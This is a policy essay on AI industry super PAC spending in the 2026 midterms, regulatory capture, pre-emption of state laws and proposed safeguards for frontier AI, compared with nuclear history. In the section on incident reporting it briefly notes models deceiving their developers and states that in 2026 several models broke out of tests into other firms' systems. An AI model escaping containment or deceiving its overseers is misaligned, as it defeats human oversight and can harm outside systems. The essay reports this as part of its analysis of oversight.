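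Some of the money is also hard to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had used shell companies to hide what they were buying (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). Each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which were registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). These are allegations by an advocacy group.

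### The elections

The two networks' largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most capable AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat may have warned other legislators that a safety bill could bring similar spending against them, but it did not give Leading the Future a friendlier member of Congress.

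After that the networks became cautious. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, Sledge found, but by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He thinks the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. A simpler reason is that a dollar has more influence in a primary, because fewer people vote and most of them know little about the candidates. As late as July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found no candidate who was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

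AI super PACs' largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. Public First spent about $857,000 on another losing Republican, Scott Singer in Florida. He was beaten by Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported with about $260,000. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

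Most commentators called the results a defeat for the industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it classed as favourable to AI. That figure means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won had similar records, and Newsweek's own scores show that Republicans tend to favour data centres. In a good year for Democrats, almost any group that had backed Republicans in close races would have lost. Leading the Future spent half its money supporting Republicans, and the Republicans backed by Public First also did badly.

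The often-quoted totals also combine cryptocurrency and AI money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by either industry had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the money came from cryptocurrency, which spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. A week later, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explained why the industry's own win rates are no more reliable than the totals. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future copied that network and also spent mostly on safe seats in the autumn.

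The ballot measures are the best evidence because people were voting on data centres rather than on a party. But they were deciding what to build nearby, where people worry about electricity bills and noise, and the results are weak evidence of what voters think of rules for AI models. The governors' races are less direct evidence. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)), and Build American AI had held up two of those states as examples to follow.

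### One national rulebook

Leading the Future mainly asks lawmakers for pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state rules on the same subject. Its two leaders said their opponents want to "erect a patchwork of regulation" (Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*). They have a good argument, because a company sells the same model in every state. Fifty sets of rules could be costly, especially for small firms, and the strictest state might in effect set the rules for the rest. The argument against them is that Congress has passed no general law on the most capable models, so until it does, pre-emption would remove state rules without replacing them. Transformer found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never given concrete details of the national standard they wanted.

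Electric holding companies in the 1920s preferred to be overseen by the states, whose regulators could not reach them, while AI companies prefer Washington, which has no comparable regulator yet. Both favoured the level of government with the weaker rules, which suggests that constitutional principle was not their main motive.

The push for pre-emption began before the campaign money. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The super PAC Leading the Future began eight weeks later. Its later spending looks like an attempt to reverse that defeat by replacing some members of Congress and frightening the rest. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs wanted to punish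 lawmakers who pushed for state rules.

Public First and Leading the Future both want federal law, and each would accept a single national law on the right terms, but Public First wants a stronger one. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First, it said the money would support opposition to pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards.

### Government as promoter

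President Trump announced OpenAI's $500 billion plan at the White House in January 2025, on his first full day back in office, and said it would create more than 100,000 jobs almost immediately. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan that predicted "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" at once. The plan also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they gave out certain funds. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Build American AI asked viewers to support the president's call for a national standard. By 2026 the government and the industry were using each other's arguments.

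The Campaign Legal Center attributes much of this to the industry's large donations to Trump's inauguration, which it says clearly won the industry influence. The timing fits, but the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Rivalry with China is another motive that does not depend on donations, as rivalry with the Soviet Union was in the 1950s. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, writes that the administration had bet its economic platform on AI, which tied Republicans in Congress to the industry's reputation.

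The Commerce Department came close to creating a dual mandate in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for dangerous abilities, but its duties now include resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The parallel with the Atomic Energy Commission is limited because the centre cannot license or forbid a model. Other governments have also promoted AI. Britain published a plan in January 2025 to spread AI throughout its economy, and has delayed its own AI bill.

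### Companies that ask for rules

Some AI companies warn that their products could be disastrous and ask governments to regulate them. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the country's lead. Brockman and Altman also proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. Brockman has since become one of the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation. Anthropic has been more consistent. It opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and endorsed California's safety law for large developers in September 2025.

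Critics think these requests are self-serving. Andreessen argued in 2023 that some executives wanted rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Stigler's theory makes the suspicion reasonable, since established firms do often gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also helps to advertise it.

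The California law fits the critics' charge poorly because its main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and spare small ones. A narrower version of the charge may still hold, since Anthropic already published much of what the law requires and so gave up little, while a rival that published less had more to do. The critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in many young AI companies, which a licensing system would hurt first. The nuclear industry also asked for rules, and General Electric supported Anderson's safety clauses in 1957 because it wanted the liability cap that came with them. Those clauses helped outsiders for decades, so a self-interested request can still produce useful oversight.

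### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies might capture regulation. They fall into five categories and range from lobbying and jobs for former officials to ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and dated from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

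Two members of the team read each article separately. They recorded the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label on which they could not agree. Some disagreements were oversights, and others arose because the categories were hard to tell apart. For example, one reader thought a company had disregarded a law, and the other thought it had also misinterpreted it. The method is legitimate, but a different team with the same list could easily have reached a number other than 249.

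The choice of articles matters even more. Lobbying appeared in about ten of the forum articles (40 per cent) and about two of the Reuters articles (3 per cent). The researchers had collected the forum articles because they were about capture, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news, although Reuters may report little lobbying.

Of the 100 articles, 49 contained an argument that seemed to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Warnings about falling behind other countries were also common. The claim that AI is essential for people to flourish, and that law should not hold it back, was among the rarest. So companies and officials seldom promised abundance when they argued about specific rules. The count may miss a great deal, because it covers news stories about regulation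 and not sources such as executives' essays about curing disease. The Reuters sample also ends before Leading the Future existed.

Birhane and colleagues write that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or show that any mechanism changed a rule. They still urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, which their count of instances can't support on its own. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, each instance is at most evidence that a company attempted capture. Birhane and colleagues' definition is also broad enough to include exaggeration and complaints of unfair treatment, both ordinary in politics. Outside the count, they are sometimes less careful. They write that Trump's order banned state regulation of AI, but a president cannot repeal a state's laws.

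### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Researchers on AI policy often turn to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and sorts them into four areas: the early years of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Publicity is not among these areas, and Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace appears mainly as a model for sharing a technology's benefits under control, in a proposal called "Chips for Peace", rather than as a campaign whose effects on regulation should be studied.

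Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear technology and AI is useful even where the two differ, because the differences show which policies will not transfer. Critics usually point out that AI is software, which inspectors can't count like fuel rods, that it changes fast, and that people disagree about its dangers in a way they did not after Hiroshima. She also repeats a warning that nobody can rerun nuclear history with a different policy. This applies especially to claims about what Strauss's promise caused.

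The most important difference for campaigns is that private companies develop AI, while the state controlled early nuclear technology. The AEC promoted reactors, licensed them and held the accident studies. AI companies now build the models and hold most of the evidence about them, and the federal government promotes the technology without licensing it. A policy monopoly like that of the 1950s is hard to imagine for AI, since state legislatures, courts and rival companies all take part in the debate.

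Most Americans had no objection to nuclear power in 1956, but most people already wanted stricter rules on AI when AI companies began their campaigns. That probably explains why so much of the money went to candidates and to the fight over state laws, and why so many of the advertisements did not mention AI. The difference in opinion also changed who opposed the campaigns. Trade unions, neighbours and the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the AEC with very little money. The best-funded opponent of Leading the Future depends heavily on money from Anthropic, which sells AI and could stop paying if its interests changed.

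Historians can also read the AEC's minutes because it was a government agency whose papers went into public archives. OpenAI and Anthropic own their minutes and the records of any discussion about what to promise the public. Without a lawsuit, a subpoena or a leak, outsiders will have to judge these campaigns mostly from election filings and published essays.

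## Warning signs and safeguards for frontier AI

Outsiders without access to a company's files can look for six warning signs in its AI campaign, all of which recur in the earlier cases. Legislators have tried a safeguard against each. A sign means that a promise could be weakening oversight, but not that the promise is false or that anyone has acted in bad faith.

### The laws and bills in December 2026

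The main American law on the most capable AI models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) reports that he then convened a working group to design a new framework. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. The law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

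New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law but ended up close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules.

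The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, to December 2027 and August 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, despite the changed political mood, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

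Congress has passed nothing comparable. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*), and Trahan has since revised it without him. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating to legislators.

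The table follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, for Anthropic's draft, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Survive |
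| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval a model needs before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Displaced, if they govern frontier AI |

### One body promotes and regulates

The AEC before 1974, the Soviet weapons ministry and Japan's economy ministry each had to both promote nuclear power and oversee its safety. The usual safeguard is to give these duties to separate agencies with separate budgets. Separate budgets matter because a promoter who controls the money for safety research can underfund it, as the AEC's reactor division did. The AEC's 1974 split only partly worked, since the Kemeny Commission still found the old promotional outlook at the NRC five years later.

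Separating oversight from promotion takes more experts. Congress kept both roles in one agency in 1954 because the country had so few reactor specialists, and governments now have few AI specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a federal blueprint, points out that a rule requiring tests before release works only if the testing agency can keep up with every release. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that Congress would have to create from scratch.

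All three bills in Congress put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. This is closer to Japan's arrangement, which put a safety agency inside the ministry of industry, than to the NRC. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has a duty to resist foreign rules on American technology. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September would avoid this conflict between promotion and regulation by creating a separate Cabinet-level department. However, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Few members of Congress are likely to vote for the ban to get the department.

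The states have done better. California sends developers' reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to promote AI. The Act that requires those reports also plans a public computing cluster, but gives that work to a separate consortium. New York's regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and the State Senate's *S. 8828* makes large developers pay all of the office's costs in proportionate shares. This would make it harder for a legislature under pressure from super PACs to cut the office's budget quietly. The office might worry about losing one of perhaps five paying companies, but a company could avoid the charge only by giving up its New York customers, because the law covers any model operating in the state.

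*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency with a dual mandate to promote research and share AI's benefits while also monitoring safety. States would join partly because membership would give them access to advanced chips. That reasoning is sound for a treaty, which no country has to sign, but it doesn't carry over to a national regulator, because companies have to obey the law whether or not they get anything in return.

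### Benefits published, risk estimates withheld

The AEC withheld its 1965 accident figures, the Ethyl company's laboratory controlled the research on lead, and TEPCO built nothing in response to its own calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami. Three safeguards work together against such failures. Compulsory publication discloses the estimates a company has already made, outside testing produces estimates it has not made, and whistleblower protection helps employees reveal the ones it has hidden.

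California requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules improve on the nuclear law of the 1950s, which let the AEC decide what people could read about accidents.

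Oversight is weakest when developers use their own models internally. They often run their strongest models before anyone outside can use them, and they send assessments of the risks of this internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to the assessments. This resembles Glenn Seaborg's 1965 letter to Congress about reactor accidents, which gave no figures, though California's office should at least see a summary of the findings.

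Accident reporting has a similar gap. California's list of "critical safety incidents" covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or by loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In 2026 several companies' models broke out of tests and into other firms' systems. The law probably does not require a report of such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. A definition like California's would have missed the Davis-Besse incident of 1977, which was a useful warning because nobody had yet been hurt.

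New York copied the definition but requires developers to report within 72 hours, against 15 days in California. Both states require notice within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. From January 2027 California must also publish an annual summary of incidents in anonymised, combined form. With so few developers, the combined figures may be uninformative, or readers may be able to identify the developers.

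Neither state requires outside testing. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could presumably describe using very few. New York's final law dropped both the audits and the whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added protections to the Labor Code for employees who report dangers, but they mainly cover those whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An AI engineer with an ordinary job might not be covered, although laboratory engineers were among the most useful witnesses on emergency cooling in 1972. European law protects a wider range of people who report breaches of the AI Act.

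The White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report. It matters who approves the auditors. The bipartisan bill would have CAISI license them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic's draft would let auditors certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on social media that under self-certification, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

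Publication carries risks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects that compulsory audits could expose trade secrets. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester make a pathogen could also help someone else make one. California lets developers redact such passages, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A later inquiry could then subpoena the full version, whereas the Federal Trade Commission often had no records to subpoena when it investigated the utilities.

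### Liability or local rules removed because of the promise

Congress capped reactor companies' liability in 1957 and exempted most hydraulic fracturing from federal drinking-water rules in 2005. The simplest safeguard is not to limit liability. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and lawsuits uncover documents. If a legislature does limit liability, it can require insurance and give the limit an expiry date.

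The Price-Anderson Act shows how an expiry date works. The original indemnity covered only reactors licensed within ten years, so Congress had to return to the subject, and in 1975 it began to move the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Every reactor owner must now contribute if any reactor has an accident. About 95 reactors paying up to roughly $166 million each, plus $500 million in ordinary insurance, make about $16 billion available, compared with $560 million in 1957. But legislators need current information as well as a deadline, and the 1965 renewal changed little partly because Congress did not have the new accident figures. In 2024 Congress renewed the Act for about forty years, which gives up most of the benefit of regular review.

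The AI laws have not capped liability. New York's Act adds to existing duties and preserves existing remedies, but it gives injured people no new right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The Department of Financial Services also has enforcement powers, and its new office can act against a developer that operates without a current disclosure statement, files false information or fails to pay its share of the costs on time.

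SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part to settle, because the blueprint it examined states the principle in one line and omits the standard a court would apply. In Europe, the Commission abandoned a directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised product liability directive covers software and removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total payments, and it applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

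No American or European law makes frontier developers buy insurance against catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed such a requirement in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), together with punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a model causes $1 million of damage in circumstances that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The court would add $10 million to the award, the expected loss from that larger risk. Companies would then pay in advance for the risk of disasters whose damages they could not cover afterwards. The difficulty is estimating the probability. In 1957, WASH-740 had no factual basis for the probability of a reactor accident, and a jury would have even less for a new AI model. Insurers might not help at first either, since in the 1950s they offered $60 million of coverage against a worst-case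 reactor accident of $7 billion.

Pre-emption, which removes local rules instead of liability, has recently lost ground in Congress. FRONTIER grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered CAISI and the independent verification organisations that FRONTIER kept (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The draft would also have displaced state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this clause would make it do more harm than good. The July version of FRONTIER displaced only new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three bills before Congress in December displaces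 stronger state laws. SAFE AI's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic's draft shows the sign most clearly. It would displace state laws on frontier AI and, unlike FRONTIER, also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only a new Act of Congress could tighten the rules. To stop a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill applies only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer,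 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of allowing the model. The court would therefore have to consider the model's promised benefits, while Commerce would have to prove its danger. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has since said that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

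California and New York already have a milder way to avoid fifty sets of rules. Either state can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict, but must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule no longer meets that standard. New York also asks for a copy of each report. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that until Congress acts, states have an opening and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that other legislatures will be watching how California puts its law into effect.

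### Promises without a date or a quantity

One warning sign is a promise of abundance that can't be tested as stated. Lewis Strauss's prediction of power too cheap to meter is the model, and Elon Musk's prediction that work will become optional comes close to it. The safeguard is an independent body that turns such promises into testable claims and reports on them. The United States had one in the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 so that legislators would not have to depend on the executive branch and industry for technical advice.

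A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, ran the Office and approved studies that congressional committees asked for. For each study, the staff set up an advisory panel that included both companies and their critics, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report set out several options without choosing one. By the end, the Office had about 200 employees and cost roughly $22 million a year.

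Its best-known test of a promise concerned missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", without giving a date or cost. The Office asked the physicist Ashton Carter to examine the lasers and particle beams that might be used. Carter worked out what each device would have to do against a Soviet attack, including Soviet efforts to defeat it. In April 1984 he concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too unlikely to be the basis of public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon's programme director wanted the paper withdrawn, but the Office stood by it after a further review by outside experts. Congress still spent about $30 billion on the programme over the next decade, though often less than the president requested.

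The Office also examined the industry that Strauss had promoted. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) concluded that, without significant changes in technology, management and public acceptance, American nuclear power was unlikely to grow that century beyond the reactors already under construction. Anyone could check this forecast, and it proved correct. But the report appeared thirty years after Strauss's speech and nine years after orders collapsed, so it mostly explained a failure that utilities had already noticed.

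A new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in September 1995. Critics said that its studies, which could take two years, were too slow and that other agencies duplicated its work. Some had also distrusted it since its paper on missile defence. The Government Accountability Office has since taken up some of its work. The episode suggests that a forecasting body needs protection from the legislators it serves, perhaps through fixed terms and a budget set several years ahead.

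The Office assessed technologies but did not routinely go back to check earlier claims, and an audit of AI promises would have to do so. For example, Sam Altman has claimed that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year. An auditor could test this by choosing a fixed set of tasks and recording each year what it costs to complete them with the cheapest adequate model. Measuring the cost per completed task would account for newer models that use many more tokens. The auditor would publish the result beside the original claim, with the company's reply. The audit would be cheap. A company could refuse to put a date on its promise, but legislators could consider that refusal when deciding how much weight to give the promise.

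No AI law in force requires anything of this kind. California's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own framework, so it prohibits understating a danger in bad faith but not exaggerating the prospect of a cure for cancer. Securities law protects investors against false claims, but it broadly protects predictions that carry suitable warnings, and it does not protect citizens who supported lighter rules because of a promise.

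### Paid advocacy that looks independent

Electric companies planted newspaper stories in the 1920s and sent telegrams in other people's names in 1935, and a group allied with AI companies has reportedly paid influencers to warn about China. The safeguard is to require whoever pays for an argument to say so where the audience will see it. Disclosure helps people judge the argument, but it offers limited protection. The Harvard study of interstate electricity disclosed its industry funding, and the industry's allies still used it to persuade senators.

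American law covers only part of the problem. Lobbyists who meet officials have to register, but a group that pays only to generate letters from the public generally does not. The Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose payment for praising a product, but a video about beating China promotes a policy rather than a product. Non-profits such as Build American AI can still keep their donors' names private. The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend on elections name donors of $10,000 or more, but the Senate has repeatedly blocked versions of it since 2010.

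Forced disclosure can harm unpopular causes. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, whose members risked their jobs and safety. A disclosure threshold as high as $10,000 would protect nearly all ordinary members. Investigators also need limits, as Hugo Black's search through millions of telegrams showed.

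None of the frontier AI laws deals with advocacy. New York will require each privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, which shows who would profit from lighter rules but not who is paying to argue for them. The laws also do not cover who writes bills. Anthropic did not hide its authorship from the legislators who received its draft bill, but the public learned of the draft only through a leak. Congress could require members to name the outside author of any bill they introduce, at almost no cost.

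### Challengers without access or expertise

Neighbours of the early American reactors had a right to a hearing but could seldom use it, while French and Soviet citizens had no such right. Intervenors need a decision they can contest, the documents behind it and money for experts. The emergency cooling hearing of 1972 shows how much they can do with the documents and a few volunteers, though it took about six months of sessions.

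American governments have tried paying intervenors, with mixed results. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission a fund for this in 1975, but businesses complained that the money went to groups that agreed with the commission's staff, and the scheme did not last. Congress has also barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying intervenors' expenses. California has paid intervenors in utility cases since the 1980s. A group that could not otherwise afford to take part can recover its costs if it contributed substantially to the decision. The utility pays, then recovers the money from its customers. Paying only for useful contributions discourages delay for its own sake, but the group has to cover its costs up front.

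California has nothing like this for AI, because SB 53 creates no decision for an outsider to contest. Members of the public can report a safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. New York uses the same wording. MONITOR's approval process would create decisions that outsiders could contest, and Congress could add a right to be heard and a fund. The European Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and lets companies that build on a model complain about its maker. A trade union like the ones that fought the Fermi reactor would have less standing than these experts and businesses.

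### False alarms

An honest forecast of large benefits can show several of these signs at once. A company may withhold a test result because publishing it would help a terrorist. Dario Amodei's timetable for biology has no starting date partly because he doesn't know when the necessary AI will arrive, and giving a precise date would be less honest. A legislator may prefer one national law simply because fifty different state laws are hard to deal with.

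The American vaccine programme of 2020 is a useful test because the promise was large and the product worked. The government promised 300 million doses by January 2021. The Department of Health and Human Services paid for vaccine development while one of its agencies decided whether to authorise the vaccines, and it protected manufacturers from nearly all lawsuits. Two of the worst warning signs from 1957, a shared department and lost liability, were present. But the promise had a number and a date, so everybody could see that companies delivered only a small part of the doses on time. The regulator also published its analysis of the trials and held a public meeting of outside advisers before authorising the first vaccine. The comparison suggests that withheld risk estimates are a better warning than a shared department or a liability cap, though one pair of cases can't establish this. Injured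 patients still had good reason to complain about the compensation scheme that replaced their right to sue.

A single warning sign proves little about whether a campaign will weaken oversight. Assume, for illustration, that one campaign in five seriously weakens oversight, and that a given sign appears in 90 per cent of those campaigns and in half of the harmless ones. Out of 100 campaigns, 18 harmful and 40 harmless ones would show the sign, so seeing it would raise the chance of harm from 20 per cent to 31 per cent. That justifies a request for the company's documents but not a ban. Two signs together are stronger evidence, though not twice as strong, because they tend to have the same causes. Nobody knows the true percentages, since historians have mostly studied campaigns that ended badly.

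### Slower gains and protected incumbents

The main objection to these safeguards is that if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a two-month review will postpone cures by two months, and some patients will die in that time. Anyone who proposes a review should admit this. But the objection applies mainly to MONITOR and to parts of SAFE AI. California lets a developer publish its risk summary on the day it releases the model, so the existing law doesn't delay releases. Disclosing sponsors, auditing promises and keeping liability in place don't require anyone to wait either.

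The reactor cost studies also suggest that the timing of rules matters a great deal, because changes to half-built plants were especially expensive. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes a related argument about AI. He classes the influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because anyone can copy it. A government can end an unnecessary review, but it can't recall a model that people have copied. These are one researcher's judgements, and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that advanced AI could be disastrous. Legislation can also cause delay. Most of SAFE AI's measures would begin only after 18 months, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider this delay its biggest problem.

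The other objection is that safeguards protect companies that are already large, because fixed costs weigh more on small ones. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. California's threshold exempts most newcomers, but over time it may also exempt models as capable as those it now covers. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about a ninth as many in two years, well below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies might pose serious risks later and told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year.

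The safeguards differ in whom they favour. Licensing probably helps established firms most, as Stigler would predict. Published test results can help a newcomer whose model is safer than the leader's, and an audit of promises would most hurt the companies that promise most. Anthropic's draft is some evidence against the idea that strict rules suit incumbents. An established company that wanted regulation to keep out rivals would presumably ask for licensed auditors and a powerful regulator, and Anthropic proposed neither. It may have left them out because it feared how the present administration would use such powers, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested. If so, its worry about a regulator that answers to the president was reasonable, and a more independent agency would address it better than a weaker law.
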